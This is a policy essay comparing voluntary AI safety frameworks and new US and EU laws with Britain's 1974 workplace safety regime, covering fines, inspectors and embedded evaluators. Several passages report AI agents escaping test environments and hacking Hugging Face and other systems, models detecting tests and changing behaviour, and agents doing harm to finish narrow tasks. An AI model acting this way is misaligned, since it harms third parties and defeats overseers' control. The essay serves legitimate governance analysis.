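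The scores also have no baseline, so they can't show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have scored 83 per cent even if the White House had never asked for commitments. King and Lenox could estimate what chemical companies would have done without Responsible Care by looking at firms that stayed outside it. Nearly every important American AI developer signed the White House commitments, so there is no good comparison group.

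Such a study can establish whether the public has any means of checking. After more than a year, the public had none for nearly half of the 480 combinations. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, and that companies report on each one after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its promises and what it has done about each. Such a page is still the company's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

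### After Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, since anyone could see whether a signatory had published its framework. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still hadn't done so ten months after the deadline.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that did exist against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Companies generally did not put a number on how much risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them pause development.

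These grades are harsh partly because Stelling and colleagues compared documents a year or two old with the practices of much older industries. They are also based on what a company has written, so a careless developer with a good framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. Neither this study nor METR's count measures how often companies obey their frameworks.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing ways of governing AI and rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design. Rost's test of accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that some body can make the company explain itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The ratings are one person's judgment, but it is hard to argue that the Seoul commitments met the last requirement.

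Even without a penalty, embarrassment has sometimes pushed companies to keep their promises. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report that its earlier promises had led people to expect. It published one about three weeks later, after complaints. Sixty British parliamentarians still signed a letter that August accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, attracted some bad publicity, and published the new version in August.

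In both cases anyone could see that a document was missing, and it eventually appeared. In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that was much harder to check, to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders learned of this only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist, and by then OpenAI had dissolved the team.

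Breaking that promise had some consequences. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

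## How much law now stands behind AI developers' frameworks?

When Leike resigned in May 2024, no law obliged OpenAI to keep its safety promises. California and the European Union now have laws in force that cover AI safety frameworks, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws answer part of the critics' objection. But the American laws punish a developer for breaking its own policy and largely let the developer decide what that policy contains, whereas Britain's 1974 Act punishes an employer for exposing people to risk, whatever its safety policy contains.

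### What stands behind a British safety policy

A breach of a general duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum, where inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in a cooling tower. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, only that the museum had exposed the public to a possible danger.

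Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that criminal rather than civil sanctions support these duties. An injured person cannot sue for breach of a general duty and has to rely on other law, such as negligence. The maximum punishment was originally an unlimited fine, and since 2009 courts have also been able to send individuals to prison for up to two years. Actual fines are much smaller than "unlimited" suggests. In 2016 a court fined part of the theme park group Merlin £5m, about 0.4 per cent of the group's annual revenue, for a roller-coaster crash in which two young women each lost a leg.

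Inspectors can also act without going to court. An inspector who thinks a firm is breaking the law can issue an improvement notice, which gives the firm at least 21 days to put things right. If an activity risks serious injury, the inspector can issue a prohibition notice to stop it immediately, without identifying a breach of the law. The firm can appeal either notice to a tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but work under a prohibition notice stays stopped unless the tribunal decides otherwise, so the firm bears the cost of delay during the dispute.

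Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies only after the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that a firm left people exposed to a risk. To avoid conviction, the firm must then show that a further precaution was probably not reasonably practicable.

In February 1975 an MP asked the government to put this burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their legal duty (Hansard, 1975). In 2002 the Court of Appeal decided that the rule was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

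Walker's reason applies well to AI developers. A company that has properly assessed a dangerous model should already have written down why its safeguards are good enough, so having to prove that they are would not be much of a hardship. None of the three American laws requires such proof.

### California

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500m and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A well-funded company that trains such a model but has little revenue does not have to publish a framework.

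California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

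SB 53 lists topics that a developer's framework must address but sets no minimum standard of safety. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could presumably address outside testing by stating that it does none.

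The developer can also change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. SB 53 is only half of enforced self-regulation, because the state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but does not approve those rules.

The committee's list of amendments shows that legislators weakened an earlier version by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum fine from $10m to $1m. An analysis for the California Legislature confirms that the fine applies to each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

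### New York and Illinois

New York similarly softened its RAISE Act after the governor signed it in December 2025. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the first version barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This ban was the closest any of the three states came to a general duty, and the final version, signed in March 2026, omits it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the maximum fines fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation, and from $30m to $3m for later ones.

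The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's framework requirements. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which may make a very vague framework easier to challenge. According to its preamble, major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but some were not providing enough consistent information. This history is fairly good evidence that voluntary frameworks can serve as prototypes for law, although New York mostly copied the practice of having a framework rather than any particular safeguard.

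The RAISE Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the regulator does not examine whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year.

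New York will at least have a specialist regulator. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law and may add reporting requirements. It is much less clear whether the office could use this power to demand better safeguards as well as better reports.

Illinois passed SB 315, a law on the same pattern, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the fines match New York's and that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. As passed by the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also delayed the duty to have a framework until January 2028.

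The auditor has to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework. That should make broken promises easier to discover, but an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had followed a very weak framework.

Only the state can seek fines under these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits for violations, while California's doesn't address them but lets some employees sue over retaliation. The 1974 Act also leaves enforcement of its general duties to public authorities, but Britain employed inspectors to do it.

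### How large is a million dollars?

The RAISE Act requires frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500m. For any of them, a $1m fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and a $3m fine for a later violation is less than 0.6 per cent. For a company with annual revenue of $20bn, $1m is 0.005 per cent, or about 26 minutes of sales.

If strengthening its safeguards delayed this company's new model by a week, it would lose $50m in profit. California's maximum fine of $1m per violation would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the fine were certain. The state would have to prove at least 50 violations to match the lost profit, so much depends on how courts count them. The total could become serious if they counted each day or each unsafe use separately, but not if they counted one bad release as one violation.

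The size of the fine may deter a developer less than a judgment that it had broken its own safety rules, which would be embarrassing and could help people suing it under other laws. But a company that expects to earn billions from a release may be willing to accept some embarrassment as well as the fine.

### Europe has the stronger law

The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to the 1974 Act. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

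The requirement to have a framework is in the AI Act's Code of Practice, not in the Act itself. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies may choose whether to sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not follow the code must show that it meets its legal duties in another way. Approved codes under the 1974 Act work in much the same way.

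The code sets more minimum requirements than the American laws do. Every signatory has to consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must define levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company still proposes what "acceptable" means, but the Commission can dispute that definition because the AI Act itself requires the company to reduce the risk.

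The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission could evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $20bn, the maximum would be $600m, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

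| Law | Does it require a framework? | Must the company follow it? | Is there a minimum standard? | Can officials stop a release or activity? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 1974 Act | Yes, a written safety policy | The duty is to be safe, whatever the policy | Yes, all that is reasonably practicable | Yes, immediately | Unlimited |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No, only required topics | No | $1m per violation |
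| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Yes | No, only required topics | Not on safety grounds | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No, only required topics | No | $1m, then $3m |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Through the code | Yes, for signatories | Partly, a duty to reduce risk and some required contents | Yes, through the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m |

### The first alleged breach

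The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against deceptive or disobedient behaviour that its framework required for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

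OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. It had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Whoever was right, the case shows a weakness in a law that makes companies follow rules they write themselves. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it in its own favour and decided whether the model met the condition. If the state sued, it would presumably have to prove OpenAI's reading wrong. Under a rule like section 40, OpenAI would have to prove that the extra safeguards were not reasonably practicable, and the ambiguity in its framework would matter much less.

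Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". His criticism is reasonable, because OpenAI could lawfully have rewritten the requirement before releasing the model.

### The agents that hacked other systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

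In early October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider investigation (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). He sued the company on 16 November. He accuses it of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering public and private computer systems (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He blames the Hugging Face hack on missing safeguards (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and alleges that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users (Bonk 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

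No court has ruled on these allegations. If California wins because OpenAI broke its framework, other developers will have good reason to treat their own as binding. If it wins on other legal grounds, the case will show that older law can restrain AI developers, but it will provide little evidence about whether frameworks are binding.

The new laws may be poorly suited to incidents like these. Under the Californian and New York definitions, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model without human supervision counts as a catastrophe only if it seriously harms more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count as an incident, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed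 to provoke it. An agent could therefore break out of a test and hack another company without the developer having to report a critical safety incident.

This was partly deliberate, since California's legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". British safety law is stricter about near misses, requiring employers to report certain dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody was nearby. An escaped AI agent that does little damage is a similar warning.

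By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover such testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agent reached someone else's computers. The companies could reply that they never intended to test it there. If they win, Europe's law will be weakest during development,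 when a developer knows least about what its model can do. The 1974 Act has no general exemption for research, and a laboratory that endangers its neighbours breaches section 3 like any other employer.

### Who should be able to block a model?

The main American proposals would give the federal government a power the states do not have. In June 2026, Anthropic published a plan under which a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared this to the technical inspections that aircraft must pass (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). He also wanted mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which would go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Fines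 under the plan would depend on global revenue (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026).

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was much more cautious. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) described its terms. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, if it involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage, and if it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could suspend a model.

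This reverses the procedure for a British prohibition notice, where the inspector stops the work and the firm must then persuade a tribunal to let it continue. The requirement that danger be imminent could also be hard to meet, because a model might clearly be able to help someone make a biological weapon months before the government knew that anyone was trying.

There is a case for involving a court. Blocking a model in error could cost a company billions and deprive many people of something useful, and a government might block a model to punish a company it disliked. But a quick appeal after a temporary block would also protect the company, and would be safer if the government was right to block the model.

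Critics compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the draft made it much harder to block a model and set no standards or licensing for the evaluators who would check it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described a separate idea that might help, in which the federal government would license and oversee organisations that audit developers.

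The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That could eliminate Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but this did not settle the complaint about blocking.

By November, Amodei was proposing five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
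- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors without people controlling the pace
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI

The last two go well beyond any law now in force. SB 53 can make a developer explain how it would handle a model that speeds up AI research, but it cannot make the developer slow down. A legal speed limit would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which its own framework cannot do.

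### Agreements between governments and companies

Two other proposals rely more on agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Amodei describes it, advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. White House encouragement may persuade companies to copy each other, but the White House also supported the July 2023 commitments, and companies kept those unevenly.

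On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Such an agreement could reduce the fear that a cautious country will lose its AI industry to a careless one. But governments have not agreed its terms, and inspectors could not enforce it without national laws.

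Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). With workplace safety, Parliament created enforceable duties without waiting for other countries. The difference is understandable because British inspectors could reach British factories, whereas most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

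### Which parts of the objection are out of date?

California can already fine a large developer for breaking its framework, and New York will soon be able to. The European Commission can now keep a dangerous model off the EU market. Critics who describe the frameworks as purely voluntary would have been right in 2023, but that description is out of date in late 2026.

The objection remains strong, in another form, against the American laws, which give legal force to whatever a company promises but don't require it to promise much. This can discourage good promises, since committing to a specific test or a pause gives the attorney general something definite to enforce, and offering only an "overall argument" for safety gives the state much less.

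In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gave reasons other than the law, and there is no good evidence that the law influenced the decision. But the change probably reduced what California could enforce.

Higher fines alone would strengthen the incentive to write vague frameworks, because precise promises would become even riskier to make. A better approach would be to impose a general duty to keep catastrophic risk as low as reasonably practicable, and to require developers to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. A vague framework would then be a poor defence, so developers would have good reason to record exactly what they had done.

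## Who is able to check a company's safety claims?

Requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate would achieve little if nobody outside the company could judge the proof. Many small British firms lacked the skill to manage their own workplace safety, and the inspectorate had too few staff to monitor them. The leading AI developers have plenty of skill, so the shortage of expertise is mainly in governments and among outside assessors. But even the developers lack good measurements for some of the risks in the frameworks.

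### Firms unlike Esso

The Robens committee found most of its examples of good practice in large companies with serious hazards. Ashton notes that it praised the safety programmes of Esso at Fawley and British Leyland at Longbridge, and the written policies of British Steel and Procter & Gamble. The committee thought that the best managements needed no persuasion, and that "small pressures in the right direction" would help bring other firms up to their standard.

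Esso could employ safety specialists, but the owner of a workshop with eight workers probably handled safety along with the accounts. The committee partly allowed for this by suggesting that only firms with about ten or more workers should have to write a safety policy. The threshold became five, and according to Ashton, people have argued ever since about whether such policies have any practical use in very small firms. An employer can write a policy promising to control dust without knowing how much dust is dangerous.

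The committee rejected a requirement for every firm above a certain size to appoint a safety officer. It also wanted inspectors to spend less time on the smallest firms, because it thought routine visits to firms with "no more than a handful of people" misused the skills of highly qualified staff. This made sense where the hazards were slight. But a small firm with a serious hazard was less likely than Esso to recognise it, and with fewer routine visits, an inspector was less likely to point it out.

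Frontier AI has the opposite problem, because the companies that create the risk also employ many of the people who understand it best. The small-firm problem could return if a new company with few safety staff and little revenue trained a dangerous model, because the California and New York laws would not require it to have a framework.

### A shrinking inspectorate

The Health and Safety Executive's staff numbers peaked at 4,545 in 1994. Tombs and Whyte report that they had fallen to 4,282 by April 2002 and to 3,753 by April 2008, a drop of about 12 per cent over those six years. The number of frontline inspectors also fell by about 12 per cent, from 1,508 in April 2003 to 1,333 five years later. These declines came in the same period as the fall in prosecutions.

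To make the comparison fair, Tombs and Whyte included in the 2008 figures staff who had by then moved to other regulators along with some of the Executive's work, such as railway safety. Without them, the Executive had 3,399 staff, of whom 1,238 were frontline inspectors.

In 2004 the inspectors' union, Prospect, asked for twice as many field inspectors, and a parliamentary committee agreed. But the Executive's most senior managers said they needed no extra resources. Tombs and Whyte attribute this to demoralisation, and remark that it is hard to imagine a senior police officer turning down more officers. The managers may also have believed they could make up for having fewer inspectors by choosing more carefully which firms to inspect.

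### How does a regulator know which firms are dangerous?

The Robens committee wanted inspectors to set priorities using accident statistics, local knowledge and other data. Hampton's 2005 review went further and proposed that firms with good records should earn some freedom from inspection so that inspectors could concentrate on the worst offenders. This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors if the regulator knows who the worst offenders are. Tombs and Whyte object that this approach assumes most firms obey the law, and a regulator that has stopped visiting those firms has no good way to test the assumption.

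Suppose two firms each have 20 injuries a year. One reports all of them and the other reports only five. An inspectorate with time for one visit will go to the first firm, because it looks four times as dangerous. If managers notice that honest reporting brings inspectors, they will report less, and the inspectorate will have worse data for choosing which firm to visit the next year.

Regulators have tried to get better information by promising firms confidentiality or leniency. *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* (Etienne, 2015) draws on about 60 interviews with managers and officials in the French and British chemical and oil industries. Firms were wary of sharing information about their accidents because it could lead to prosecution or bad publicity, or help a competitor. Etienne concludes that such arrangements are usually fragile, and cites American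 studies in which firms that were promised immunity disclosed information selectively. Random inspections like California's avoid this problem because a firm cannot escape a visit by leaving injuries out of its reports.

A government has only about a dozen AI companies to watch, so the harder choice is which models, tests and incidents to examine inside each one. It hears about most of these from the company itself. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, would normally rely on OpenAI's own summary to learn about the risks of a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Employees can fill some of the gaps, as they did in 2024 when they told Fortune about the missing computing power.

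### What can governments test?

The main public bodies that test or supervise frontier models began with very different resources and powers:

| Public body | Early resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £100m for the taskforce it grew out of, 2023 | None in statute; developers agree to testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m from Congress for 2024 | Began with voluntary testing agreements |
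| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 | Enforces the AI Act for the Commission, which can restrict models and impose fines |

The European office has the strongest powers, but its planned staff included lawyers, economists and administrators, not only people who could test a model. Private funding for evaluation now exceeds some of these public budgets. METR alone raised about $71m in commitments in six months of 2026, seven times what Congress first allowed the American centre for a year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1bn in evaluation over five years.

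Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in April 2026, criticizes public testing. But the British institute has since produced a result that any private evaluator would be pleased with. On 1 December 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

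The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity. A public body can therefore check at least one of the ratings a developer gives its own models.

It helped that a break-in has a fairly clear outcome, while a claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much harder to test. OpenAI had also already given the models its worst risk grade, so it had little to fear from the result. The check would matter more for a company that had graded a model's risk too low, but that company could refuse to cooperate because the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

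### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic started giving METR such access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would instead show this material to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions.

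Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, though its other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

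OpenAI used outside testers for years before it embedded any. It arranged external assessments of GPT-5's ability to deceive, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. In mid-November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

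The case for embedding evaluators is that outsiders see too little. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR said its non-public evidence came from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An outside reviewer who works this way has to know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, talk to the people who are worried about it, and come across a problem that nobody thought to mention.

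Deeper access also creates a security risk, because attackers could steal a developer's secrets from the evaluator instead of the developer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and systematically probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to a developer's secrets would be a more attractive target.

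### What Anthropic removed

The first big test of the arrangement came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, which is much broader than a right limited to a few agreed categories.

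METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

Relying on an evaluator who has read both the public and private versions of a report is still better than having to trust Anthropic, as the company's August 2026 Risk Report illustrates. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the figure in its research threshold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly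 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Without an evaluator who had read both versions, the public would not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. A bank examiner works for a public authority, the bank cannot remove the examiner, and the authority can order the bank to change its practices. The examiner's findings are usually confidential, so the public often learns less about a bank than it now learns about Anthropic, but nobody who reads METR's reports has a duty to act on them.

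*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Anthropic has since said that it cannot veto METR's findings, which answers part of the complaint. But Anthropic gave METR this freedom voluntarily, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement after a report it dislikes. So far METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low. The arrangement would face a harder test if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

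### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It therefore does not depend on a fee from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

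Evaluators' ties to companies and regulators are hard to avoid while so few people can do the work. METR now evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, and it also gives technical help to the EU AI Office, which supervises both companies. METR can therefore compare the two developers, which neither can do for itself, but its blind spots could also affect both companies and their regulator.

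Accenture is a different kind of assessor, since it makes its money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Anthropic's models. An evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would embarrass a commercial partner. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support it.

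An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people re-check some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants polluted less.

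The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Most of the scheme would suit AI. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its regulator, and a similar levy could pay evaluators chosen by a public body. A lottery would be harder to copy because so few evaluators are qualified, and re-checking a result may require access to the model's weights. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, made this last point in October, EconoTimes reported. She added that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

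### Could rivals check each other?

Competitors have the expertise that governments lack. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, where they discussed one another's good and bad performance in private. Etienne recounts a study by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute remarkably successful at self-regulation. Rees attributed this less to secrecy than to the institute's real authority over its members and the standards they had come to share.

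Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by explaining a mistake to another operator. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from competitors. Developers would probably share a warning about a dangerous capability more readily than the details of how they train a model.

### Can the developers measure the risks themselves?

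An evaluator with complete access still depends partly on what the company has measured. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Some of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Any careful reviewer might have caught the missing answer, an ordinary mistake that Anthropic made despite its expertise in AI.

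METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. Its own tests had suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. This is reasonable evidence about a model that people have already used for months, but a company deciding whether to release a new model cannot draw on a record of public use.

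More data does not always show whether a safety claim is true. METR found in its November assessment that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it. If the system's developers and invited reviewers are both unsure, a regulator with a smaller staff is unlikely to do better by reading the same documents.

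AI models also create a difficulty that inspectors measuring factory dust never had. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. Disclosure works well against ordinary commercial secrecy, but it cannot reveal what the developer does not know.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two incidents involving Anthropic's AI agents and shows how a developer can know about a weakness and still fail to control it. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models' behavior. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the safety documents for earlier models.

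## Who speaks for the people exposed to the risk?

Employees often notice a danger before inspectors or outside evaluators do. The Robens committee called worker involvement "quite central" to its inquiry, and British workers eventually gained stronger rights than the committee had proposed. Employees of AI developers have a good deal of informal power but no comparable rights, and the wider public has neither.

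### From consultation to representation

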